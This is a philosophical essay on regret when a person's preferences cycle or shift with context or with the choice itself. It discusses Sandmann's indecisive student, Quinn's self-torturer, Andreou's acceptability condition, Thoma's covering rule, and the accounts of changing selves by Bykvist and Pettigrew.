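# Unavoidable regret when a person's preferences cycle or shift across contexts

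## What regret and incoherent preferences mean

Decision theory, the study of how people choose and how they ought to, usually starts with a person who can rank their options from best to worst. That person can avoid regret, as far as anyone can, by choosing the top option. But some people have no top option. Suppose a student choosing a university subject prefers physics to philosophy, philosophy to political science, and political science to physics. Whichever subject an assistant suggests, she would rather study one of the others. If it suggests physics, for example, she would rather study political science.

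This student comes from Sandmann's *Irrationality and Indecision* (2023), where she is called Sophie and has no assistant. Her preferences are incoherent in the most obvious way. Similar trouble can arise for people whose preferences shift with their surroundings or change because of what they chose.

### Rankings, utility functions and cycles

A person strictly prefers A to B when they rate A above B, and is indifferent between them when they rate the two equally. A is "at least as good as" B, in the person's own view, if they strictly prefer A or are indifferent. Nobody can strictly prefer A to B and B to A at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats this rule, called asymmetry, as part of what "preference" means.

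Transitivity is a further demand, and philosophers dispute it much more. It requires that anyone who strictly prefers A to B and B to C also strictly prefers A to C. The student violates it. Given her first two preferences, she should prefer physics to political science, but she has the opposite preference. She therefore has a preference cycle, which means she strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so no option is at least as good as every other.

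A utility function gives each option a number, in such a way that the person strictly prefers one option to another exactly when its number is higher. Economists once used "utility" for a quantity of pleasure. In modern theory the numbers only record preferences, and they cannot record a cycle. Suppose some function *u* did represent the student's preferences. Then:

$$u(\text{physics}) > u(\text{philosophy}) > u(\text{political science}) > u(\text{physics})$$

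Together, the inequalities would require the number for physics to be larger than itself. That is impossible, so no such function exists.

A weaker standard would not help the student choose. Sandmann compares two standards she might use. The stricter one requires a subject at least as good as every other. The weaker one requires only a subject that no other subject beats, which is often easier to satisfy, for instance when a person cannot compare some of the options. But each subject loses to one of the others, so none meets either standard. For a person indifferent between all three subjects, every subject would meet both.

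The student can easily choose between any two subjects when she considers only those two. If she forgets about philosophy, she picks political science over physics. Sandmann objects that this ignores her preference for philosophy over political science, which she may think relevant.

Some cycles also disappear or stop mattering when the person learns more. The student might discover mathematics and prefer it to all three subjects, so the cycle among them would no longer affect her choice. Or she might learn that philosophy students can take classes on quantum theory, which was what drew her to physics, and come to prefer philosophy to both of the others. An assistant who knows the course catalogue could bring about either change, and that seems the obvious thing to try first. The hard case is when her preferences still cycle after she has heard everything relevant.

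It does not take stupidity to get into this position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a buyer choosing between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. The buyer prefers box 1 to box 2 because the red ball is nicer and the other two colours are on a par. Box 2 beats box 3 on the green ball alone, and box 3 beats box 1 on the blue. Each comparison looks sensible by itself. (There is some sleight of hand here. The buyer finds the red ball in box 3 on a par with both of the other red balls, while liking one of those better than the other, so transitivity has already failed for the colours before anyone compares the boxes.)

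Many economists still regard transitivity as a requirement of rationality, and the best-known argument for it is the money pump. A stamp collector with cyclic preferences pays 10 cents to swap stamp A for stamp C, another 10 to swap C for B, and another 10 to swap B for A. The collector now owns the original stamp and is 30 cents poorer. But the argument requires a series of trades, and the student chooses only once, so she cannot be money-pumped, as Sandmann points out. Her problem is that whichever subject she takes, she likes another one better, so she cannot justify her choice to herself.

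### Preferences that differ by setting or follow from the choice

A person's preferences are context-dependent if they rank the same options differently depending on the setting, the person's mood or the way of asking, regardless of what the person has chosen. An office worker who would take an apple straight after lunch may want a chocolate bar at the end of the afternoon. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, tested a similar case on 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam. Each employee chose a snack for delivery one week later, some when they were likely to be hungry and some just after lunch, and could change the choice when the snack arrived. Hungry employees chose more unhealthy snacks for the following week than full ones did, and employees overall chose far more unhealthy snacks on the day than in advance. The effect of hunger may be less reliable than this suggests. *The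 impact of hunger on indulgent food choices* (2024), a study of 461 people, describes the evidence as mixed, with some experiments failing to find the effect.

The office worker differs from the student in a way that matters for regret. At one o'clock there is a best snack, the apple, and at five o'clock there is a best snack, the chocolate bar. Each setting has its own utility function and nothing is wrong with either. Two options are enough to produce the reversal, whereas a cycle of strict preferences needs at least three. Regret comes in only when a choice made in one setting meets the preferences of another, as when hungry shoppers get home, eat, and look at what they bought. (The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez holds that a person can have opposed preferences at a single moment, under two descriptions of the same options. Dohrn (2024), in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*,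 doubts that these are really preferences.)

Choice-dependent preferences change because of the option taken. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), gives the example of parenthood. Some people who were fairly indifferent to raising a child come to value it above almost everything else once the child arrives. As with the snacks, there may be two perfectly good rankings, one before and one after. But the parent's devotion follows from having become a parent, whereas the office worker will be hungry at five o'clock whatever they ordered last week.

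This kind of change can remove regret as well as cause it. Someone who did not much want a child, but had one and now adores it, has nothing to regret by their present preferences, even though they took the worse option by their earlier ones. Pettigrew's puzzle is which of the two sets of preferences the person should use when deciding, and the same puzzle has to be solved to say how much regret the decision carries.

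### Three meanings of "regret"

In the structural sense, a person regrets a choice if they preferred another available option at the time. When their preferences form a cycle, this is true whichever option they choose, because for each one, in Bermúdez's words as Dohrn quotes them, "there will always be something she prefers to it". This definition doesn't require the person to feel regret, and philosophers can dispute whether it should be called regret at all.

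Measured regret is a number: how far the chosen option falls short of a stated comparison option under a stated set of preferences. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the standard version. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, considers a person who must act without knowing which state of the world obtains, that is, how the matters outside their control stand. Write *I(f; i)* for what the act *f* yields in state *i*. The shortfall of *f* in that state is

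$$L(f; i) = \max_{f'} I(f'; i) - I(f; i)$$

which is the most the person could have got, had they known the state, minus what they did get. Take an even-money bet that wins or loses one unit. A person who declines it has a shortfall of 1 if the bet would have won and 0 if it would have lost. A person who accepts has a shortfall of 0 if it wins and 1 if it loses. Savage called this quantity "loss". He knew that others called it regret and disliked the word, partly because it seemed to him "charged with emotion" and partly because it suggests that the person will find out about the shortfall, which they may never do.

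Measured regret depends as much on the options a person had as on how well they did. The forum post *Choice begets regret* describes Liam, who becomes a well-paid software developer, a career worth 300 units of satisfaction to him. His best option was to run a spaceship company, worth 1,000. His measured regret is therefore 700, which is more than that of two acquaintances with the same preferences and worse lives, because they never had such good options.

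Subtracting utilities to measure regret also requires information about how strongly a person prefers one thing to another, not just how she ranks them. For a student with an ordinary ranking of three subjects, the utilities 3, 2, 1 and 300, 2, 1 record the same order, but the regret of taking the second-best subject is 1 on the first scale and 298 on the second. Decision theorists usually try to get information about preference strength from choices between gambles. The student with the cycle has no utility function, so her regret can't be measured by subtraction. One substitute that can represent a cycle without contradiction is the pairwise margin, a number for how strongly she prefers one subject to another when she compares only those two.

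Zeelenberg (1999), in *The use of crying over spilled milk*, defines felt regret as the negative emotion people have when they realise or imagine that they would now be better off had they acted differently. It requires thought, because a person has to compare what happened with what might have happened. It brings a sinking feeling, an urge to kick oneself and a wish for a second chance. Within a page, Zeelenberg also uses "regret" for the computed difference between outcomes, so the word is ambiguous even in careful writing. Some theories combine the two meanings on purpose. In regret theory, which economists developed in 1982, people value each outcome partly by comparing it with what another choice would have given in the same state of the world, and they consider that comparison before they choose.

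Each of the three can occur alone. Suppose the student enrols in physics, enjoys it and never thinks about political science again. She passed over a subject she preferred, but she feels no regret, and her shortfall has no number until someone chooses a way to compute it. Suppose instead that a cautious person who prefers not to gamble declines Savage's bet and never learns that it would have won. The shortfall is 1, but this person took the option they preferred at the time and feels no regret. Finally, a different student, with an ordinary ranking, takes her favourite subject, and it suits her better than either of the others would have. During a bad week she wrongly imagines that she would have been happier in philosophy. She feels regret, although her measured regret is zero and she passed over nothing she preferred.

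Felt regret can be hard to escape even when a person's preferences are coherent. In Zeelenberg's example, someone who bets on a horse may regret the wasted stake if it loses and regret not having staked more if it wins. Wanting more money rather than less involves no cycle, so felt regret is poor evidence about whether a person's preferences are coherent. Dohrn makes a related point about Macbeth. Bermúdez reads Macbeth's remorse after killing the king as a sign that he held opposed preferences all along, but Macbeth may simply have changed his mind.

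Machine learning researchers use "regret" in the measured sense. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the shortfall in expected return (the total reward expected over time) compared with an optimal policy (the best available rule for acting). *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to short stretches of behaviour, and defines regret so that optimal behaviour always has none. Both definitions start from a reward function, which scores what happens, so some policy always has zero regret.

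The student cannot give her assistant a function like that. Whichever of the three subjects the assistant recommends, she will prefer another, so a rule against recommending a subject when she prefers another would exclude all three. Although some regret is unavoidable, it may still matter whether she gives up a subject she likes slightly better or one she badly wants, and whether she will mind afterwards.

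## When preferences cycle, is every option regretted?

The student who prefers physics to philosophy, philosophy to political science and political science to physics seems bound to regret whatever she studies. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Her preferences over the available subjects form a cycle.
2. She still has each of these pairwise preferences when all three subjects are on offer.
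3. A person has reason to regret taking an option if they prefer another that they could have had.

So she has reason to regret whichever subject she takes.

How much this argument proves depends on what "regret" means. In the structural sense, the third premise is true by definition and the conclusion is not very interesting. The conclusion is more interesting if "reason to regret" means that it would make sense for her to mind.

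### Do the preferences survive when all the options are on offer?

Some philosophers define a student's preference for political science over physics as a disposition to choose political science when physics is the only alternative. On that definition, we can't infer from the preference what she would choose or regret if philosophy were also available. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) make the related point that a cyclic ordering does not extend from pairs to larger sets, so three options in a cycle have no best member. But the lack of a best option doesn't imply that any of the pairwise preferences has disappeared. With all three subjects available, the student can still like political science better than physics.

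Sometimes a bigger menu changes what a person would choose, because it carries information about the options. *Intransitive Choices* (1996) models a chooser whose beliefs about the quality of each option depend on what else is on offer. Kirchsteiger and Puppe prove that even if these beliefs differ only minutely between menus, cyclic choices will appear under any practicable description of the situation. Suppose the student visits three colleges, each offering a different pair of her three subjects, and guesses how well a college teaches one subject from what else it offers. Her three choices could then form a cycle. At a fourth college that offers all three subjects, she would have a single set of beliefs and might well have a favourite.

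The larger menu can also change the person's preferences. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) describe a person with cyclic preferences as "frozen" when he faces all three options, because he prefers another option to each of them. They suggest that he may then re-evaluate his preferences and probably change them to remove the cycle. If he does, he has an ordinary ranking and the argument no longer applies to him.

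Redescribing options can be a way of cheating. Sandmann notes that if people may do it however they please, everyone counts as rational more or less by definition. Sandmann worries less about this when asking whether a person is undecided, since that depends on how things look to her, and the same seems true of regret. The student will stop longing for physics if she sincerely comes to see philosophy as a way of doing quantum theory, but not if an adviser just relabels the subjects to remove the cycle.

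Other preferences don't change when the menu grows. Andreou (2019), in *Regret, Sub-optimality, and Vagueness*, considers someone who is eating chips and does not want to overindulge. She prefers eating one more chip to stopping, and knowing that she could stop at plenty of other points doesn't remove or reverse this preference. It only makes it harder for her to decide where to stop. That seems right, and the argument depends only on some people's cycles persisting when they see every option.

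### Regretting a choice while standing by it

Andreou takes regret to be, roughly, mourning the loss of a forgone good. On that account, for a person to regret passing over an option, the option must have had something good about it that they have now lost. Preferring that option is not quite enough by itself.

Andreou is interested in "continued endorsement" cases, where a person looks back on a choice, still endorses it, and regrets it anyway. At first this seems confused. Someone who takes a twenty-dollar bill instead of a ten has no reason to regret losing the ten, because the twenty fully makes up for it. So it seems natural to think that such regret makes sense only when the two goods differ in kind. A person who misses a concert to attend a friend's wedding can be glad they went and still be sorry they missed the music. The student fits this pattern well. Political science offers things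 that physics doesn't, so if she takes physics she has something to regret, however content she is.

Andreou argues that people can regret missing a good even when it does not differ in kind from the one they chose. One argument uses a fanciful set of options in which there is always a better one. A person would have such options if, for example, they could name any whole number and receive that many dollars. If they name ten million, a higher number would have brought them more, and the extra money is exactly the same kind of thing as the money they got. But they had to stop somewhere, so they can regret missing the extra money and still stand by their answer.

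Nobody gets offers like that, so Andreou turns to vague goals. No particular chip turns a snack into overindulgence. However many chips a person has eaten, she would rather eat one more, yet she would also rather stop at twenty than eat two hundred. Like the person naming a number, for every stopping point she has another she prefers, even though her options are finite and familiar. She can stop at twenty, stand by that decision, and still slightly regret not eating the twenty-first.

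The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell has suggested that the goals people call vague are usually just graded. Each chip would then make the snack slightly more excessive, and at some point this would presumably outweigh the added pleasure, so there would be a best number of chips and no cycle. Andreou replies that overindulging can be both vague and graded, and notes Chappell's concession that some goals may really be vague.

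If Andreou is right, the step from preference to regret mostly holds, but in a weak form. An option that a person prefers will usually have some good that the chosen one lacks, which gives them some reason for regret. That reason may be slight, as when the missing good is a single chip. Even if every option gives some reason for regret, the strength of that reason can differ enormously between options.

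### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn devised a case in which the same structure leads to disaster. *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence* (Budolfson 2024) describes Andreou's version. A man wears an electric device with 1,001 settings, from 0 (no current) to 1,000 (excruciating pain). Once a week he may compare all the settings and then move up by one. He receives $10,000 for each move up, but he can never permanently return to a lower setting.

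In the first week he compares 0 with 1. He can't tell them apart with any confidence by how they feel, and setting 1 comes with $10,000, so he moves up. The same reasoning applies a week later when he compares 1 with 2, and it still applies at 999. After about nineteen years he has ten million dollars and is in agony, and he would gladly give all of it back to be at 0 again. He prefers each setting to the one just below it, so if he stops at 20, he would rather have stopped at 21. But he also prefers the bottom setting to the top one, so his preferences form a cycle like the student's, though a much longer one.

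Quinn thought that simply calling these preferences irrational was too easy for theorists and too hard on the self-torturer. The preferences come from wanting money and disliking pain. The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum suggests that the self-torturer should look for a setting that is good enough and stop there. Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, objects that this asks too little. It seems irrational for the self-torturer to stay at 0, which he finds satisfactory, when 20 would have been great.

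Andreou's own answer starts from the fact that people sort options into categories, such as "terrible", "satisfactory" and "great", as well as comparing them with each other. A person's preferences can cycle while the categories stay in order. For the self-torturer, the low settings might be bad or satisfactory, the middle ones good or great, and the high ones terrible.

Andreou then proposes that an option is acceptable only if the person prefers no other option to it or, when for every option there is another they prefer, only if it falls squarely within the highest category available. A bad option can therefore be acceptable if all the options are bad or terrible, but a satisfactory one is not if a good one is available. So the self-torturer should stop somewhere in the great range, even though he will then prefer the next setting up.

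This condition has to apply to the whole series of choices. The categories have blurred edges, and no single step takes him from a clearly great setting to a clearly worse one, so a rule applied to one step at a time would never require him to stop. Andreou writes in *Choosing Well* (2023), a book on such cases, that ignoring small differences can be disastrous because they add up to big ones.

### Does he need the categories?

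Thoma's *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them* (2024) is one of several commentaries on the book that the journal *Philosophia* published that year. Thoma agrees that rationality can judge a whole series of choices, but argues that this makes the categories unnecessary. Preferences are enough, on this view, as long as the self-torturer consults all of them and not just his preference between the current setting and the next.

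Thoma uses a rule that Nicholas Miller introduced in 1980 in work on tournaments and voting. Option Y "covers" option X if the person prefers Y to X and also prefers Y to everything that they prefer X to. The rule is never to end up with a covered option. This excludes the outcome of the stamp collector who pays 30 cents to get back to stamp A. Having stamp A and the 30 cents covers having stamp A alone, because the collector prefers having the money too, and with or without it prefers stamp A to stamp B and stamp C to stamp A.

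A shortened self-torturer shows how the rule works on longer cycles. Give him six settings, 0 to 5. He prefers each setting to the one just below it, because he can't feel the difference. When settings are further apart he can feel it, and there he prefers whichever comes earlier in the order 2, 1, 3, 0, 4, 5. Setting 1 covers three of the others:

| Setting | What he prefers it to | Does he prefer setting 1 to all of these, and to the setting itself? |
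| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4, 5 | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | Yes |
| 5 | 4 | Yes |

No setting covers 1, 2 or 3, so the rule keeps him away from both ends of the dial without mentioning categories. But he prefers 2 to 1, 3 to 2, and 1 to 3. These remaining settings form a cycle with the same structure as the student's, and the rule doesn't settle which to pick. It also excludes none of the student's options.

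Suppose the student finds physics great and political science merely okay, but still prefers political science to physics. The covering rule would let her take political science, but Andreou's condition, which uses the categories, would not. Thoma replies that anyone who prefers what she finds okay to what she finds great is mistaken in one attitude or the other, so the case is poor evidence that a theory of rationality needs both.

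Thoma's reply applies beyond this example. If the categories have sharp boundaries and the options in a cycle fall into different ones, the person must at some point prefer a lower-category option to a higher-category one. Otherwise, as she moved from each option to the one she prefers, the category could rise but never fall, and she could not return to the option she started with. The self-torturer avoids a definite clash of this kind only because the boundaries between his categories are vague, so Andreou's solution depends heavily on vagueness. Tenenbaum (2024), in *The Categorial and the Relational in Rational Choice*, also examines whether categories can play the role Andreou gives them in such cycles.

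Andreou can answer on practical grounds. The full device has 500,500 pairs of settings, too many for anyone to consult their preference about each, but a person can often tell whether a setting is great or terrible without comparing it with others. Thoma allows that such categories may be useful summaries of a person's preferences, but denies that they are the ultimate standard of rationality.

### Choosing an option one disprefers

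Andreou and Thoma agree that a rational person may knowingly choose one option while preferring another. When preferences cycle, the person prefers some other option to whichever one they choose, so a theory that forbids such choices rules out every option in the cycle.

Taking an option is much harder to defend when one prefers every alternative to it. Suppose the student could also study geology. She thinks all four subjects would be great, but she likes each of the other three better than geology. Andreou's condition does not exclude geology, since it falls in the top category. The covering rule excludes it, because she prefers geology to none of the others, and so any subject she prefers to it covers it. Andreou offers the condition as only part of an account of acceptability, and the covering rule seems right here. She can at least defend taking physics by saying that she prefers it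 to philosophy, but she has no similar defense for geology.

The opposing view is that the cycle is the error and she should correct it before she chooses. Adler (2025), reviewing *Choosing Well*, describes the "classical model" behind this view. It treats preferences as rational exactly when they are complete, meaning that the person can compare any two options, and transitive. (Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, who helped to develop regret theory, also reject the demand for transitivity, for reasons of their own.)

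Budolfson sets out the classical case against the self-torturer. The first payments are worth more to him than the extra pain, and by the end the extra pain is worse than the payments are good. So somewhere there is a best setting, and at that setting he should not want to go up. Economists reason in the same way about the best level of pollution. To put numbers on it, suppose that each increase in pain costs him one unit of wellbeing and that the *k*-th payment is worth 100/*k* units. At setting *n* his total gain is

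$$V(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{100}{k} - n$$

The hundredth payment exactly makes up for the pain that comes with it, and every later payment falls short. He does best at 99 or 100, gaining about 419 units either way. At 1,000 he is about 251 units worse off than when he started. On this view he shouldn't prefer 101 to 100.

But moving from 100 to 101 makes him worse off by only about a hundredth of a unit. Budolfson raises a further case on the revisionary side, in which a person starts at the best setting, knows it, and gets one chance to go up by one. Going up brings $10,000 and a change in pain that seems insignificant. Preferring to go up can seem rational, even if the person agrees that it would leave them slightly worse off. If it is rational, then preferring one more step could be rational at every setting, and the preferences would cycle again.

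This description may not be fair. At the best setting, the next increase in pain matters about as much to the self-torturer as the next $10,000, so if the money is significant, the pain is too. People who find this absurd, because he can't even feel the increase, doubt that an imperceptible difference can matter as much as $10,000. The dispute over whether his cycle is rational is largely about whether they are right. That question matters less for the student, whose cycle involves no imperceptible steps, and a defender of her preferences would need a different argument.

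Thoma thinks that preferences can be mistaken by the person's own standards, whether or not they cycle. People usually start from what they like and dislike about each option and form a preference late in their deliberation, and they can make mistakes in the process. A person might even prefer an option they consider worse in one respect and better in none. Economists who study how to help people with inconsistent preferences already assume that some of those preferences misrepresent what the people want.

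This limits the argument from cycles to regret. If the student prefers political science to physics only because she slipped up in weighing them, that preference gives her no reason to regret taking physics. Correcting slips may remove many cycles, but not necessarily all of them, and Thoma allows that some cycles may contain no slip.

### Having reason to regret without having made a mistake

Nobody at setting 0 knows what it is like to live with the pain and money of the higher settings, so any plan to stop at a particular setting is guesswork. Budolfson therefore advises the self-torturer to go up one setting at a time until he can tell that he has passed the best point, and then stop. By then he will know that he would have been better off at a lower setting, and he can't go back, so he has reason to regret his last few steps. But he made no mistake in taking them if that was the only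 way to find out where the best point was.

The student has enough information. Sandmann separates the problem of choosing from the problem of justifying the choice to oneself, and describes a version of her who solves only the first. She picks a subject, remains unhappy with it, and accepts that she could never have justified the choice. Her unhappiness doesn't show that she should have chosen something else, because if she had taken political science, she would be wishing for philosophy.

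Other people with cyclic preferences do make mistakes. Andreou holds that it is irrational to end up with an option if another available option was better in one respect, by the person's own preferences, and the same in every other. The stamp collector does this by ending up with the same stamp and 30 cents less.

The self-torturer who ends at 1,000 has gone wrong too, but it is harder to say when. Andreou discusses a similar example from Tenenbaum. Someone wants to write a book, and no single missed session of work will prevent it, but if she skips every session when she would rather do something else, she won't write it. Tenenbaum concludes that a person can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. Andreou is not so sure. A would-be author who browses the web with a document called "book" open may at that moment be frittering away her life, and this can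 be irrational even if the minute of browsing isn't. On either view she has wasted years to regret, but only on Andreou's might she also have particular afternoons to regret.

A person's regret is therefore weak evidence about how well they chose. When the student says in her second year of physics that she would rather be doing political science, her adviser learns nothing that her original preferences didn't already imply, and she would have had a similar complaint about either of the other subjects. By contrast, when the self-torturer says at 1,000 that he would rather be at 0, he could have avoided what he regrets.

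## When preferences change with the setting or with the choice

A person can end up preferring whatever they did not choose even if their preferences never form a cycle. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, gives the example of someone deciding whether to marry. If they marry, they will take up perfectionist ideas about marriage, find that their own falls short, and prefer being unmarried. If they stay unmarried, they will keep less exacting standards and prefer being married. Suppose they would rate the two lives as follows:

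| | Rating of married life | Rating of unmarried life | Measured regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If they marry | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| If they stay unmarried | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Each row is an ordinary ranking, so this person's preferences are coherent at every moment. The student already prefers another subject when she chooses, but an unmarried person who would rather be married gets what they prefer by marrying, and only afterwards comes to prefer being unmarried.

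Marrying would leave this person with less measured regret (2 rather than 5), but staying unmarried would leave them more satisfied with the life they actually lead (7 rather than 4).

### Can we compare the two sets of ratings?

Philosophers often speak of a person's different "selves", meaning the person as they are at different times or would be after different choices. Both pieces of advice assume that a point on the married self's scale is worth the same as a point on the unmarried self's scale, but this doesn't follow from either self's preferences.

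If we triple the married self's ratings, to 12 and 18, they still represent the same preferences. But the regret of marrying rises from 2 to 6, so the person would now minimise regret by staying unmarried. If we instead add 5 to the married self's original ratings, making them 9 and 11, the regret of marrying is still 2, but the married self now looks more satisfied than the unmarried one. So we need a common unit to compare the two selves' regrets, and also a common zero to compare their satisfaction.

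Setting each self's worst life at 0 and best life at 1 by convention doesn't settle the matter when there are only two lives, because regret is then 1 and satisfaction is 0 whichever life the person chooses.

Bykvist has a better way to fix the zero. People favour some lives, disfavour others and are indifferent to the rest, and indifference can serve as zero for every self. This is enough to compare a self who loves their life with one who hates theirs, but in the marriage example both selves favour their lives, so we still need a common unit. Bykvist argues that people often compare strengths of feeling, for example when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. How much someone favours a life can also be understood as how strongly they prefer it to something they are indifferent to. Anyone who wants to compare the two regrets has to compare strengths of preference too, so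 they can't consistently object to comparing how much each self favours their life.

Others doubt that such comparisons are possible. Greaves and Lederman (2018) examine one way of using preferences to compare the well-being of different people and conclude that it isn't promising. The philosopher L. A. Paul has a similar worry about comparing one person's different selves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggests that even comparisons within one person are difficult. But the married and unmarried selves share every memory from before the wedding, which should make them easier to compare than two strangers.

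The person may need only a rough comparison of the two scales. If the common zero is kept and one point on the married scale is worth *k* points on the unmarried scale, the regrets are 2*k* and 5, and the satisfactions are 4*k* and 7. When *k* is below 1.75, the two pieces of advice conflict as they did at first. Between 1.75 and 2.5, both favour marrying. Above 2.5 they conflict again, but now minimising regret favours staying unmarried. So to conclude that the original conflict remains, the person only has to be confident that married points aren't worth much more than unmarried ones.

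### Why Bykvist ignores lives the person never leads

Bykvist sides with satisfaction. On this view, how good a life is for a person doesn't depend on how they would have felt about it if they had never led it. We should compare what the married self thinks of married life with what the unmarried self thinks of unmarried life, and ignore the 6 and the 12. *Prudence for changing selves* (Bykvist 2006) draws the same conclusion about prudence, which means choosing well for one's own life. Bricker (1980) anticipated the idea in *Prudence*, which also judges acts by what they contribute to a person's life as a whole.

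I think the best argument for Bykvist's view comes from cases where regret is plainly a bad guide. Suppose a person is choosing between two jobs, and would detest both if they took the first but love both if they took the second. They would never prefer the job they turned down, so their measured regret is zero either way, but they should obviously take the second. In an example from Pettigrew, avoiding regret leads to the worse choice. One menu gives you lemon sorbet, along with a pill that makes you love the sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. The other gives you the ice cream, along with a pill that makes you hate both, but the ice cream slightly less. Only the second menu is free of regret, even though you would hate the ice cream it gives you and would have loved the sorbet from the first.

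Bykvist also shows that trouble follows if we let people's attitudes to unled lives count. It is tempting to think they should count at least when they agree, so that if a person would prefer A to B whichever of the two they led, A is better for them. Bykvist calls this principle Dominance. Now take three lives:

| Life the person leads | Their ranking, best first |
| --- | --- |
| A | C, A, B |
| B | A, B, C |
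| C | B, C, A |

Someone leading A or B prefers A to B. Someone leading B or C prefers B to C, and someone leading C or A prefers C to A. By Dominance, A is better for them than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Every ranking in the table is transitive, but combining rankings from different lives produces a cycle. Whichever life this person leads, they prefer another, just as the student prefers another subject.

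Another approach is to judge the choice by the preferences the person will have after making it. But then, whether they marry or stay unmarried, the other option would have been better. They can't use this standard to decide, because they would have to know what they will do before working out what they should do. Some decision theorists advise choosing an option that will still look best once chosen, but neither option here meets that condition.

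Bykvist also considers a compromise, which subtracts measured regret from the person's rating of the life they lead. In the marriage example, this produces a tie, since married life gets 4 − 2 = 2 and unmarried life gets 7 − 5 = 2. One objection is that adding an option can change how the original two compare. Suppose the unmarried self would rate life as an explorer at 50, while the married self would rate it at 5. The regret of staying unmarried then rises to 43, and the value of that life falls to −36, though the person would be no less happy in it. Married life stays at 2. We could exclude lives the person could never have had, but the problem remains if they could have been an explorer.

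Bykvist's more serious objection is that the compromise counts regret twice. Each rating covers a person's whole life, including any regret they feel. If the unmarried self spends evenings wishing they had married, the 7 already reflects those evenings. If they never think about it, Bykvist doesn't see how missing a preferred life makes theirs worse, since "the absence of a good does not make a bad".

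This seems right about felt regret but less convincing about regret that nobody feels. Many people who think satisfying preferences makes a life better think so whether or not the person feels anything. They could hold that an unmarried person who strongly prefers to be married is missing something, even on days when it doesn't bother them.

Personal ideals are another difficulty for Bykvist's rule. Someone may want to be honest and healthy in future, even if by then they have become dishonest and lazy and no longer care. If they would like the lazy life more once they were living it, the rule seems to count that life as better for them. Bykvist can reply that the rule applies only to lives of equal objective worth, and an honest life may be more worthwhile than a dishonest one. But that reply doesn't cover purely personal ideals, such as staying in the town where one grew up.

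### Giving weight to the person who is choosing

Bykvist's model assumes that a person has the same attitudes throughout whichever life they lead. This leaves out the person now making the decision, who matters a good deal in practice.

Pettigrew includes them. A person is something like a corporation made up of past, present and future selves, and the present self is its current chief executive. When this executive decides, the value of an outcome is a weighted average of the ratings that all the selves in that life give it:

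$$U(o) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, u_i(o)$$

Here $u_i(o)$ is self *i*'s rating of outcome *o*, and $\alpha_i$ is that self's weight. The weights can depend on whether the present self has benefited from another self's sacrifices, how many memories and beliefs the two share, and how similar their values are.

Suppose the person deciding about marriage is unmarried and rates marriage 12 and staying unmarried 7. If we ignore past selves and give the present self weight α and the future self weight 1 − α, marrying is worth 12α + 4(1 − α). Staying unmarried is worth 7 whatever the weights are. So the person should marry if α is more than 3/8. With equal weights, marrying is worth 8, which is more than 7.

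Pettigrew agrees with Bykvist that what a future self thinks of the life they didn't get is irrelevant, so the married self's rating of 6 for not marrying still doesn't count. The rating of 12 for marriage counts only because the present self, who exists whatever happens, also rates marriage at 12.

Including the present self matters most when every future self would be content. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but waiting three months would remove that risk. Whichever child she has, she will love that child and prefer having had them to the other. Her future selves are therefore equally satisfied either way, and her present preference for waiting breaks the tie. Most people would add that the child's interests matter here too. Being glad afterwards is weak evidence of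 a good choice when the choice itself produced the gladness. Pettigrew discusses the same problem with nudges, where people may approve of having been nudged only because the nudge changed their values.

Paul objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as other people, when the difficulty was how to see a very different future self as oneself at all. R. A. Briggs proposes a different restriction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes. Under it, a person gives priority to the preferences they actually have over those they would have had, but treats their present and future preferences alike.

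Paul's best-known argument is about an earlier problem, how a person gets the numbers in the first place. A "transformative experience" teaches a person something they could not have learned without it, and also changes what they care about. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of a 2014 book on the subject, Paul imagines that all your friends have become vampires and love it. You can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one, and your friends now have vampires' preferences. Paul thinks that becoming a parent is similar. If marriage is too, someone who has never been married may be unable to work out the 4 in the table, and their 12 may be a rating of something they can't really imagine. Paul's solution is to ask instead whether you want to discover who you would become.

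Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, finds this sensible for someone wondering whether to taste a durian, but frivolous as a reason for having a child or joining a war. Bykvist adds that people can predict they will like an experience without knowing what it is like. If they are unsure how much they will like it, they can assign probabilities, as they do with other uncertain outcomes. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022), which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This suggests that marriage and parenthood pose no special obstacle to estimating the ratings, though people may predict both kinds of feelings poorly.

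### Imagining what another self would have done

What a married person missed by marrying depends on what they would have done if they had stayed unmarried, though so far we have treated the unmarried life as one definite thing. Krähmer and Stone (2005) model this complication in *Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*. Someone studies either economics or philosophy and then chooses a career. If he studies economics, he has to guess which career he would have chosen as a philosopher to judge whether he should regret his choice. Had he studied philosophy, he would have had to make the same sort of guess about his career as an economist.

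In the one-decision version of the model, a person's utility is

$$\phi(x) + \theta\,\rho\big(\phi(x) - r\big)$$

where φ(*x*) is the value of what he gets, *r* is his best estimate of what the best forgone option would have given him, and θ is how much he cares about the difference. The function ρ is zero when he does exactly as well as *r*. It drops more steeply below that point than it rises above it, so falling short hurts more than doing better pleases. With two decisions, *r* also depends on what he believes his other possible self would have done. In a "regret equilibrium", each possible self does the best they can given their beliefs about the others, and all of those beliefs are correct.

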